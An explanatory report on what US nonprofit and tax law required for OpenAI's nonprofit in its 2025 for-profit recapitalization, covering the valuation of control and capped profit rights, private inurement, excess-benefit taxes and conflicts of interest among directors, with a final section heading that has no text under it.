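# Marcus Owens on what OpenAI's nonprofit was owed in its for-profit restructuring

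## Who Marcus Owens is and what he said about OpenAI

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 the charity added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, and by the end of 2024 its board was proposing to turn that subsidiary into a more conventional company. OpenAI completed a revised version of the change on 28 October 2025. During the restructuring, lawyers, state officials and at least one competitor argued over what American nonprofit law requires a charity to receive, and to keep protecting, when control of a business or valuable property passes from it to a for-profit company.

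Marcus Owens is a Washington tax lawyer who has spent much of his career on questions of this kind, including ten years as director of the Exempt Organizations Division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Searches for "Marcus Owens" and "Marc Owens" found no comment by him on OpenAI, but they did not cover the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, most of Bloomberg's coverage or his firm's own news pages, where he may well have commented. Without such a comment, this report cannot attribute a position on OpenAI to him and has to rely on the rules on charities and their property themselves.

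### Owens's career and the lawyers whom reporters quoted

According to *Marc S. Owens*, his profile at his law firm, Loeb & Loeb, Owens was the "chief decision maker" at the IRS on the design of federal tax rulings and enforcement programs for exempt organizations. He was also the agency's main contact on these matters with Congress, other federal agencies and state regulators. His work with state regulators is relevant because OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation operating in California, and the attorneys general of both states took an interest in its plans.

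In private practice, Owens has represented charities, private foundations and trade associations in matters ranging from applications for tax exemption to investigations by the IRS and state attorneys general. By late 2024 he co-chaired the firm's nonprofit group. The firm lists executive pay and "excess benefit" taxes among his main subjects and describes him as a frequent commenter on exempt organizations.

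The excess benefit rules are among a few related limits on who may profit from a charity. Section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes excess benefit transactions, in which a charity's insider receives more than the insider gives in return. Federal tax law also forbids private inurement, which is the passing of a charity's earnings or assets to its insiders. Private benefit is broader than both because it covers any more than incidental gain to private interests from a charity's activities, whether or not the people who gain are insiders. If an executive received shares in OpenAI too cheaply, all three problems could arise. Private benefit could still be a problem if the shares went to an outside investor with no say in the charity.

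The reporters who covered OpenAI's plans in some detail went to experts other than Owens. Beaty (2024), in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*, an Associated Press (AP) story of 12 October 2024, quoted Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, and Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer at the firm Venable. OpenAI was then considering a restructuring but had published no plan. Horwitz argued that when the charitable and commercial sides of a joint venture conflict, the charitable purpose must always take priority. Steinberg was less concerned about how far OpenAI had moved from its early plans. He thought a charity may change its plans as long as it reports the change on its annual tax returns, which OpenAI had done.

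Six weeks later Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, expressed a view similar to Steinberg's. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI’s problems* that Jones thought commercial motives and a charitable mission "aren't necessarily mutually exclusive", and that a conflict between them need not be a problem while the charity's goals take precedence. This is close to Horwitz's rule, but Jones drew a milder conclusion, suggesting that it might explain why no attorney general or IRS official had publicly challenged OpenAI.

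By February 2025, OpenAI had a restructuring plan, and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival AI company, had made an unsolicited offer for the charity's assets. Horwitz had also become more critical. In AP News' *How Elon Musk $97.4 billion bid complicates matters for OpenAI* (2025), she described an organization that had bound itself to a public purpose, told investors to think of their money as more like a gift, and then, after growing large, wanted to own the result. She said this "seems like a real violation of the promise." Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School told Ghaffary, in *Elon Musk's bid to control OpenAI complicates for-profit transition*, that the directors' duty is to the charitable mission, which left them free to refuse Musk.

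The professors and practitioners largely agreed that the mission comes first, but they differed over whether OpenAI's conduct had already strained that principle. Their opinions can't substitute for Owens's, but they suggest that a former IRS official's view would have been most useful on that disagreement.

### OpenAI's structure before the change

OpenAI's charity, called "the nonprofit" below, had the legal name OpenAI, Inc. and has used the name OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. The hosts of *Profit or Purpose*, a Chicago Booth podcast episode on OpenAI, explained that the nonprofit started out as a tax-exempt organization under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code and as a non-stock corporation, which has no owners or shareholders. A board of directors was responsible for ensuring that its work and property served the public.

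In law, charitable assets are property that a charity holds and must use for its charitable purpose. A charity can sell its property, but the usual measure of what it should receive is fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if both were informed and neither was under pressure.

The nonprofit's stated charitable purpose differs between documents. Its certificate of incorporation, as the Daily Journal recounted, gave the purpose as funding research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence. Its public filings had a loftier goal, to advance digital intelligence for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The latest version that AP News quoted, from 2020, commits the nonprofit to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI better than humans in every area, benefits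 all of humanity. The wording matters because a body whose purpose is to fund research could continue as a grant-maker with no company to run. It is harder to see how a body that must *ensure* a good outcome from AGI could do so after giving up control of the company building it, a question AP News raised about the December 2024 plan.

The founders added the for-profit arm because they ran short of money. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who has since left, told the journalist Kelsey Piper that they had "reached the limits of our fundraising ability as a pure nonprofit." In March 2019 OpenAI adopted a hybrid structure in which investors put money into a subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. Hetzner traced the model to health care, where in 1998 the IRS began to let nonprofit clinics team up with for-profit competitors as long as the nonprofit kept final control.

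The arrangement therefore depended on the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI wrote that control into its terms for investors. The subsidiary's operating agreement, quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". A notice on OpenAI's website said the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

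The other unusual feature was a cap on returns. Piper wrote in *Inside OpenAI's multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company*, a Vox article from autumn 2024, that the cap for most investors was 100 times their original investment. If someone invested $1 million and their share of the profits came to $150 million, they would receive $100 million and the nonprofit would receive the other $50 million.

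The cap would usually have made no difference, because investments hardly ever return a hundredfold. But it would have mattered a great deal if OpenAI built the world-changing technology it was aiming for, since nearly all the profit above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit. So the nonprofit held a claim that would probably pay nothing but could conceivably pay trillions, which made it hard to price. Piper counted it as one of three things the nonprofit owned, along with control of the subsidiary and much of OpenAI's intellectual property.

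It is unclear how much the nonprofit's control was worth in practice. In November 2023 its board used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to resign en masse, Microsoft (OpenAI's largest investor) offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and the board had begun to change. Piper inferred that the nonprofit had "power on paper and none in practice". That seems a little too strong, because investors began to push for a more typical company after the episode, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Piper cited. They would have had little reason to press for the removal of a power they thought was ineffective.

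### The plan, the reversal and the October 2025 deal

In the autumn of 2024 OpenAI raised more than $6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and the reported terms required it to complete a for-profit conversion within two years or return the money. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, promised in a statement that in any restructuring the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive "full value for its current stake". He did not specify there what the stake consisted of or whether "full value" included anything for control.

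OpenAI published its plan in December 2024. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would hold shares in the new company, lose control of the business and concentrate on making grants. Fortune (2024) reported that the board wanted the change to secure the for-profit arm's long-term success and help the nonprofit raise funds and pursue its mission.

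That defence has some merit, since a rich foundation can do things that a board with a contested veto cannot. But it assumes that the foundation can carry out the mission by spending money. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) attacked the plan on this point, arguing that OpenAI could abandon its nonprofit purposes only under specific conditions, which probably did not exist. On this view, a fair price would not have fixed the plan, because the nonprofit would still have given up the means of doing what it was set up to do.

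OpenAI changed course on 5 May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would continue to control the business, though the subsidiary would still become a PBC (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general to answer a petition that accused it of breaching a charitable trust and violating the terms of its tax exemption. Its lawyers wrote that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts."

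Agreement with Microsoft took longer. Fortune (2025) reported that the negotiations lasted nearly a year, had been the main obstacle to a deal, and ended with Microsoft taking 27% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI calls the transaction a recapitalization, meaning the exchange of the old profit rights for ordinary shares in that company. The nonprofit received about 26%. Its tax filing valued this holding, together with rights to further shares, at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quoted the New York Times. The day the deal was completed, the California Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the office had secured concessions on charitable assets and safety.

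The nonprofit remained in control, but it holds roughly a quarter of the shares, so its control has to rest on something other than its shareholding. It gave up its claim on profits above the cap. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, investors used to have a right to a limited share of profits, with the excess going back to the nonprofit, but now the investors, the employees and the nonprofit all hold regular equity that grows in proportion.

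This makes the expert comments from 2024 and early 2025 harder to use, as it would any comment by Owens from those months, if one came to light. The lawyers who spoke then were mostly considering a nonprofit that was about to lose control of its company, and much of the argument was about how much it should be paid for that control. In the final deal, the nonprofit kept control, at least formally, and traded an uncapped claim on very uncertain future profits for a fixed proportion of the shares.

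## Keeping assets in charity and paying fair market value

American law allows a charity to sell almost anything it owns, provided the value stays in charity. So when the nonprofit gave up its claim on OpenAI's profits above the cap, it had to receive something worth at least as much. That amount was very hard to determine because outsiders did not know exactly what the nonprofit owned and control of a company has no quoted price. Some critics also thought control was not for sale at all.

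### Why charitable assets stay in charity

Part of the rule comes from federal tax law. Beaty explained that money or property donated to a tax-exempt organization must stay in the charitable sector. An organization seeking exemption under section 501(c)(3) must also commit its assets to charity, usually in its founding documents, so that they go to another charitable or public use if it dissolves. OpenAI had pledged that all its "assets are irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

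State law lets the attorney general enforce that pledge on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries, who are usually too many and too scattered to sue. The beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In California, the attorney general's supervision extends to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there, under the statute cited at the start of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI.

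Darryll Jones, the Florida A&M law professor, wrote in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024) that, strictly speaking, a charity can never convert into a business. A so-called conversion is a sale of some or all of the charity's assets to a buyer who uses them for profit. The charity's directors have legal duties over the property but no right to gain from it. Jones regarded taxpayers as the real owners because they had subsidized the charity through its tax exemption and its donors' deductions. The buyer therefore has to pay at least fair market value, after bargaining at arm's length (each side negotiating for itself), and the proceeds become charitable assets.

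Suppose a charity owns a laboratory worth $10 million and sells it to a company for $6 million. The company's owners have gained $4 million that belonged to charity. If the company pays $10 million instead, the charity loses nothing, because it holds the same value in another form.

The charity normally receives the payment itself if it continues to operate, but if its whole operation becomes a for-profit, the buyer generally pays another charity. California dealt with such conversions by health insurers in the 1990s. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, nonprofit insurers could become for-profit companies only after permanently securing their charitable assets for the public good.

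NBC News' *A nonprofit on top, billions below* reported that Luís Calderón Gómez, a tax law professor at Yeshiva University, thought a for-profit OpenAI was unlikely to be able to buy the nonprofit's assets at fair market value, given the company's reported valuation of $500 billion. That is a serious obstacle to paying in cash, but OpenAI planned to pay in shares, so the two sides had to agree on what fraction of the company the nonprofit deserved. The drawback is that a charity paid in shares has most of its wealth in a single company.

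### What the nonprofit might have owned

In February 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit had two employees and $22 million in cash and other assets, according to *Elon Musk Leads $97.4 Billion Bid to Control OpenAI* (2025). Any value in the billions came from its rights over the for-profit company it controlled.

Piper counted much of OpenAI's intellectual property among the nonprofit's possessions, but Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that the for-profit company held assets such as the rights to OpenAI's models. If so, the nonprofit owned those assets only indirectly, through its interest in the company, and a price that included both the assets and that interest would count the assets twice.

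The nonprofit's right to govern AGI was a special case because it would have mattered little until AGI existed, but could then have mattered more than everything else the nonprofit had. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), signed by law professors, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, recalled Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft had no right to them under its contract.

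The claim on profits above the cap was no easier to value. Rose Chan Loui, who directs the nonprofit program at UCLA's law school, told Transformer that the nonprofit was probably entitled to no more than 50% of the company's future profits, because OpenAI's tax filing listed no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on a single statement in a tax form and gives only an upper limit. Transformer reported that even valuation experts could not tell whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

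### Why control has a price of its own

Control is worth money because it changes what a company may do with its profits and technology. Suppose investors would value a company at $100 billion while a charity can overrule its profitable decisions, and at $130 billion once the charity can't. The extra $30 billion exists only if the charity agrees to give up control. A seller under no pressure would not give up that control for free, and a buyer who paid, say, $15 billion for it would still gain.

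OpenAI's investors acted as if such a gain existed. If OpenAI missed its two-year deadline for restructuring, investors could reclaim their money with 9% interest. Michael Labriola, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, told Transformer that removing the charity's control would significantly increase OpenAI's value to investors. The repayment terms are weaker evidence than they look, though, because investors also wanted the profit cap removed, and the terms don't show how much each change mattered to them.

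Lawyers disagreed about whether the nonprofit had to be paid for giving up control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of the investment firm Hangar Management, told Transformer that the law did not require a payment for control separate from the nonprofit's share of the company's valuation. Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz thought that the nonprofit had to be compensated for everything of value it lost, including control. Their view fits the definition of fair market value better, because a willing seller would not accept a total that left out the value of control. Blackistone may still be right that control doesn't need to be listed separately.

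The December 2024 plan seemed to leave out payment for control. OpenAI (2024) promised the nonprofit shares "at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors" in place of its existing interest in the for-profit. Not For Private Gain objected that this exchanged one economic interest for another. The plan put no dollar value on control, so the nonprofit might have received nothing for losing it.

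### What the published figures measure

Four large numbers appear in discussions of what the nonprofit was owed or received. They are not successive estimates of one thing.

| Date | Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures | Treatment of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $78.5 billion | Half of a $157 billion valuation | The most the nonprofit's profit rights could justify, if the 50% limit is right | Left out |
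| February 2025 | $97.4 billion | The offer from Musk's group | What one group of bidders offered for the nonprofit's assets | Included |
| October 2025 | $130 billion | 26% of a $500 billion valuation | The ordinary shares the nonprofit received | Kept by the nonprofit, with no price |
| December 2025 | $167 billion | $140.2 billion in shares plus $26.8 billion in rights to shares | The nonprofit's holding at the end of the year | Kept by the nonprofit, with no price |

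OpenAI reportedly planned to give the nonprofit less than half of the $78.5 billion, which was never an offer. Reports in late 2024 suggested a stake worth about $37.5 billion, or 24% of the company at its valuation then. By January 2025 the reported figure was about $30 billion, which was 19% of the old valuation but only 9% of the $340 billion at which OpenAI was then reportedly raising money.

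With his bid, Musk tried to put a market price on the nonprofit. His backers included Valor Equity Partners, Baron Capital and Hollywood agent Ari Emanuel's investment fund, according to Fortune (2025). Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that if the directors wanted a fully for-profit company, the charity had to be "fairly compensated" for losing control of such a powerful technology. Whether or not the bid succeeded, a high offer could force OpenAI to pay the nonprofit more to become independent of it.

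The board unanimously rejected Musk's offer. "OpenAI is not for sale," Bret Taylor said. CBS News reported that, after a court filing added new conditions, a lawyer for OpenAI wrote to Musk's side that the offer was "in fact not a bid at all". Even without those conditions, the offer would have been poor evidence of fair market value, because the seller was unwilling and control may have been worth more to Musk, a competitor who was suing OpenAI, than to other buyers. Still, it would have been awkward for the board to hand control to anyone else for much less without explaining why.

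Musk's bid came to 62% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation, but 29% of the $340 billion valuation reported in early 2025. The 29% is close to the 26% stake that the nonprofit eventually received. Musk's bid would also have bought control, whereas the nonprofit kept control along with its shares.

The value of the nonprofit's stake rose from a reported $37.5 billion to $130 billion, much more because OpenAI's valuation rose than because the terms improved. Its share of the company went from about 24% to 26%. The improvement is larger compared with the January 2025 reports, and the nonprofit also kept control, which is a gain over every version of the earlier plan.

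The $167 billion figure comes from the tax filing that the New York Times reported on 1 December 2026. According to the article, which Slashdot quoted, the nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. The shares alone rose from $130 billion to $140.2 billion in the two months after the deal, and the total had almost certainly risen again during 2026, according to the article.

### Shares in exchange for the profits above the cap

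Whether the nonprofit received full value in its $130 billion stake depends on what it gave up. Reporting from 2023 put its direct share of the old company at only about 2%, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Its main financial asset was the right to all profits above the caps.

As a simplified example of how the two kinds of claim differ, suppose the caps let investors and employees take at most $1 trillion in total.

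- If OpenAI earned $800 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would receive nothing from its old right. A 26% share would bring it $208 billion.
- If OpenAI earned $5 trillion, the old right would bring the nonprofit $4 trillion, and a 26% share $1.3 trillion.

The two claims are worth the same at lifetime profits of about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit is better off with shares if profits are lower than that, and with the caps if they are higher. The real calculation would be much messier because it would have to account for different caps for different investors, new shares issued over time, and profits that might arrive decades from now.

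People who expected OpenAI to become by far the most valuable company in history therefore thought the exchange was terrible. The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had still held the majority of future profit interests and had given up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Someone who expected OpenAI to be merely a very successful technology company could reach the opposite conclusion from the same terms. That view was awkward for OpenAI to take, because in 2019 it had told the public that success would bring in "orders of magnitude" more than it owed its investors and staff.

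Another argument is that the restructuring lets the nonprofit get money sooner. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Profits above the cap might have come too late to pay for research on AI's risks, while a foundation can sell shares or borrow against them much earlier.

The nonprofit did keep some claim on extreme success. Besides its 26% stake, it received a warrant, a contractual right to obtain shares in the future. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit will receive these shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. The further the price exceeds that target when the warrant expires, the more shares the nonprofit receives, so the warrant partly replaces the old cap.

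OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant could bring or the details of the caps. The Not For Private Gain signatories concluded in November 2025 that a full assessment was impossible without this information, but they thought it unlikely that the shares and warrant together matched what the nonprofit had given up. The $26.8 billion in the later tax filing is presumably the warrant's value, but that figure doesn't show the warrant's terms or what the old profit rights were worth.

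The signatories also worried that the warrant would encourage the nonprofit to favor speed over caution. They described the target as a tenfold rise in the share price within 15 years. According to OpenAI, the warrant depends on the price at the end of that period, so a quick rise that later reversed would earn the nonprofit nothing. This makes the incentive to rush weaker than the signatories feared, though the nonprofit still gains from a higher share price.

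Jones had noted that when a price is hard to determine, the law usually accepts the result of a fair process. Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal, but her announcement contained no valuation. California's agreement relies on OpenAI's representation that the recapitalization was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The public can't check either judgment against the figures.

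### Whether control could be sold at any price

Not For Private Gain argued in April 2025, when OpenAI still planned to remove the nonprofit's control, that a charity must use its assets for its particular purpose and that doing some other kind of good is not enough. The signatories, who included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton, considered this the main issue, and calculating what the nonprofit was owed did not address it. They imagined a nonprofit devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

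The signatories relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision that held that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. An action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is beyond the charity's legal powers, even if the charity gets a good price. They also argued that no sum of money could now buy as much influence over AGI as the nonprofit already had.

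Chan Loui and Horwitz wrote in Bloomberg Law that before a charity can change its purpose, a court must find that the existing one has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. The new purpose must then be as near as possible to the old one. They saw no case for illegality or impossibility. "Wasteful" refers to a charity with more money than it can use, and OpenAI was complaining of too little. They also doubted that investors' dislike of nonprofit constraints would persuade a court that the purpose had become impracticable.

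They thought the nonprofit could stop being the parent company and pursue a similar purpose from outside if it received fair market value, including compensation for lost control, and if most of its board members had no financial interest in OpenAI or its partners. Its work would also have to include monitoring AI companies. The plan to give money to health care, education and science fell far short of this.

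OpenAI answered in December 2024 that the mission needed capital. It had estimated in 2019 that building AGI would take about $10 billion, but major companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI said investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares, and that a successful company would make the nonprofit far richer and able to "easily do more than control the for-profit". Its lawyers also rejected part of the legal premise, referring in their May 2025 letter to a "purported charitable trust".

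The argument about capital has some merit. Control of a company that has fallen far behind its competitors would give the nonprofit little influence over how AGI turns out. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation also supports OpenAI's position, since it mentions "conducting and/or funding" AI research as ways to pursue the purpose. A foundation that paid for safety research would fit that description even if it controlled no company. But this shows only that the nonprofit may make grants. The directors would still have needed a reason to think that grants would do more for the mission than control, and OpenAI's post did not compare the two.

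The signatories had also asked why simplifying the shares required removing the nonprofit. OpenAI's final deal suggests it didn't, since the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors even after ordinary shares replaced the capped profit rights. The signatories still considered the deal a significant downgrade, because the nonprofit had previously controlled the company's management and now had direct approval rights only over safety and security. Investors therefore got some of the freedom they wanted, so the deal can't prove that they would have accepted the old degree of control.

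Owens has no known comment on OpenAI, so neither side can claim his support. The final deal did not require a court to decide whether a full price would have been enough. The question could return because, under the California agreement, the nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, Class N. Its board may choose to give up these shares, and the agreement sets no price for them. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control of the company.

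## Private gain, conflicts of interest and enforcement

A charity can receive a fair price for its property and still break the law if private parties gain too much from its work. OpenAI's employees and investors held stakes worth billions of dollars in a company that a charity controlled, and some of the charity's directors also worked for other technology or investment firms. Federal tax law sets different limits on private gain depending on who benefits.

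### Who may gain and how much

The ban on private inurement to insiders is absolute, but the broader ban on private benefit allows incidental gains. Whether a gain is incidental depends on its nature and size compared with the public benefit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026).

Insiders are people with control or influence over a charity. Someone with no formal position can qualify through a close working relationship with it. The ban on private inurement covers a charity's property as well as its income. When Anclote Psychiatric Center sold a hospital to its board members for much less than fair market value, the Tax Court found private inurement, and an appeals court agreed.

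| Rule | Who gains | Gain allowed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private inurement | An insider | None | Loss of tax exemption |
| Private benefit | Anyone | An incidental amount | Loss of tax exemption |
| Excess benefit (section 4958) | An insider, the insider's family or a company they control | None beyond the value given in return | Taxes on the insider, and sometimes on managers |

Revoking a charity's tax exemption is a blunt penalty because it falls on the charity, while the person who gained may keep the money. Congress therefore added section 4958 in 1996, which taxes the insider. The IRS can impose this tax instead of revoking the exemption, or it can do both.

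### How the tax on insiders works

Suppose a charity's chief executive buys an asset worth $100 million from it for $60 million, an excess benefit of $40 million. Under the US Code's *Taxes on excess benefit transactions* (2018), the executive owes a first tax of 25% of that excess, or $10 million. The executive also has to correct the deal by giving back the $40 million, plus anything else needed to leave the charity no worse off than if the executive had dealt with it under the highest fiduciary standards.

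If the executive fails to correct the deal in time, a second tax of 200% adds $80 million, bringing the total tax to $90 million on a gain of $40 million. The IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* explains that someone who returns only part of the money pays the second tax on the rest. The taxes go to the government, so the charity recovers its loss only through the correction. The second tax is so high that an insider would almost always do better to repay the charity.

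The directors who approved the sale face much less risk. A director who knowingly took part can owe 10% of the excess benefit, which would be $4 million here, but the law caps this tax at $20,000 per transaction. Directors who relied on a professional's reasoned written opinion generally owe nothing.

Insiders can't avoid the tax by resigning shortly before a deal, because the law covers anyone who had substantial influence in the previous five years. It also covers benefits that a charity provides indirectly, so routing shares through a subsidiary would not necessarily avoid the tax. Section 4958 does not apply to private foundations, which get their money from few sources and face a stricter tax on most dealings with insiders, even those at fair prices. OpenAI's founders set up the nonprofit as a public charity, and calling it a foundation does not by itself change that.

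The hardest part is often proving what the asset was worth. A board can protect itself by having only members without a conflict approve the deal in advance, relying on suitable data such as the prices of comparable assets, and keeping a written record of its reasons. Under tax regulations, the price is then presumed fair, and the IRS has to show otherwise. If the board in the example had followed these steps and its appraisals had all come out near $60 million, the IRS would need strong evidence for its figure of $100 million. The IRS lost a valuation dispute in *Caracci v. Commissioner* in 2006, when an appeals court accepted the taxpayers' valuation and found no excess benefit.

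### Why control matters in a joint venture

Outside investors' gains mainly raise the question of private benefit. The IRS set out its approach to joint ventures in Revenue Ruling 98-15, released in March 1998 while Owens directed its Exempt Organizations Division. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Rules on Hospital Partnerships* (1998) reported that more than 60 such partnerships already existed and that the ruling put many of them in doubt, although Hetzner described the IRS as beginning to allow them that year.

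The ruling compares two hypothetical hospitals, which Salins and Friedlander discuss in detail in *Update on Health Care Joint Venture Arrangements*. Each hospital puts all its operating assets into a company it shares with a for-profit partner and receives an interest equal in value to its contribution. Each plans to spend its income on grants for community health, but only one keeps its tax exemption.

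The hospital that keeps its exemption chooses three of the company's five directors. The company's governing documents require directors to put the charitable purpose ahead of profit whenever the two conflict. An unrelated firm manages the hospital. In the other venture, each partner chooses three directors, so the charity can block major decisions but can't make them alone. The documents impose no charitable duty, and a subsidiary of the for-profit partner manages the hospital under a contract it can renew indefinitely.

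The second hospital resembles the nonprofit in OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which would have given up control, received shares at a supposedly fair value and made grants. The hospital did not keep its exemption even though it received full value. The comparison is imperfect because the ruling treats the shared company as a partnership whose work counts as the charity's own. A charity that only holds shares in a corporation might keep its exemption through its grants alone. The ruling therefore fits OpenAI's old subsidiary, which began as a limited partnership, better than the present corporation.

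Explaining the ruling to The Chronicle of Philanthropy at the time, Owens said the IRS would look beyond a venture's formal structure and ask "Who's calling the shots, what's happening to the money?" No single feature would decide whether a charity lost its exemption. He was talking about hospitals, 17 years before OpenAI existed, so his remarks aren't evidence of what he thought of its restructuring, but they describe how the division he ran approached the same kind of problem.

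The IRS later applied this approach to a real charity in *Determination Letter 201744019* (2017), which revoked the exemption of a nonprofit that had leased its hospital to a for-profit operator. The lease required a charity-care policy, but the IRS concluded that this was not enough because the nonprofit could not enforce a community-benefit standard or keep ultimate authority over the hospital.

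OpenAI's final structure is strong by the ruling's standards on appointments, because the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, but weaker on the directors' duties. The first hospital's charitable purpose came before profit in every decision, whereas OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security matters and can weigh shareholders' interests on everything else. Not For Private Gain also pointed out that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, although shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

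### Altman's equity and the directors' other interests

In September 2024, news organizations reported that OpenAI was considering giving Sam Altman a stake of about 7%, which would have been worth about $11 billion at the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion. Altman was an insider because he was chief executive and a director of the nonprofit, so the board would have had to show that his services justified the award. The board could have cited founders of other technology companies who own far more than 7%, but they are a poor comparison because founders usually get their shares when a company is worth very little.

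Altman received no shares in the October 2025 recapitalization, so the deal did not test this. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a former director of the nonprofit, did have a stake. He revealed at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that it was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The size of Brockman's stake does not show that he received an excess benefit, because shares that later became very valuable may have been reasonable pay when OpenAI granted them. Judging whether he did would require the dates and terms of the grants, an estimate of their value at the time, and the board's records.

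Directors can also have conflicts without owning any of OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo, whom OpenAI described as an independent director in 2025, runs Quora, whose Poe app offers chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. Bret Taylor, the chair, co-founded Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents. A decision about OpenAI's prices or products could affect both businesses, though neither role proves that a director acted improperly. A director in that position would normally disclose the interest and stay out of the decision.

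OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. They can't be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's own board decides whether a director meets the last requirement. Not For Private Gain warned that the board could interpret that requirement too narrowly and called for the attorneys general to check its decisions.

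The overlap between the two boards is a bigger problem, in my view of the evidence, than any one director's outside job.

When the deal closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit's main power is to appoint and remove the company's directors, so most of its directors would be judging their own performance. They also have different duties in each role.

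Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company. That overlooks the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. But Altman's return within days supports a weaker version of the criticism, and a board made up almost entirely of the company's own directors seems less likely to try again.

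### The coalition's petition and OpenAI's answer

On 9 April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, arguing that OpenAI had failed to protect the nonprofit's assets. The coalition wanted the attorney general to stop the restructuring, have the assets properly valued and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition in May.

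In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, its lawyers replied that the nonprofit's assets were mainly its interests in the for-profit subsidiary, and that nobody had diverted these to private use. They said that when the nonprofit transferred other assets to the subsidiary in 2019, it received a capped stake that matched their fair market value, according to an independent valuation its board had requested. They also argued that employees' stakes served the mission because OpenAI could not otherwise recruit the people it needed.

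The tax rules encourage evidence such as an independent valuation, but the letter didn't include the valuation's amount or method. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 2019 price was fair.

OpenAI's lawyers argued, with good reason, that private gains don't automatically break the law, since a charity can pay staff and work with investors. It is harder to establish whether the gains were incidental to the public benefit, and the lawyers' letter did not compare the two. The lawyers cited Mozilla as a precedent because the Mozilla Foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. But that foundation owns all of its company, whereas OpenAI's investors and employees have a claim on most of the profits, so Mozilla gives little guidance on how much outside shareholders may gain from a business that a charity controls.

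The lawyers also accused the coalition of misunderstanding the plan, because the nonprofit would keep control. This was unfair, because OpenAI's published plan on 9 April was still for the nonprofit to give up control, and OpenAI changed the plan only on 5 May. The change did weaken the coalition's request for a valuation that included the price of control, since the nonprofit was no longer selling control.

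### What the IRS, the states and the courts did

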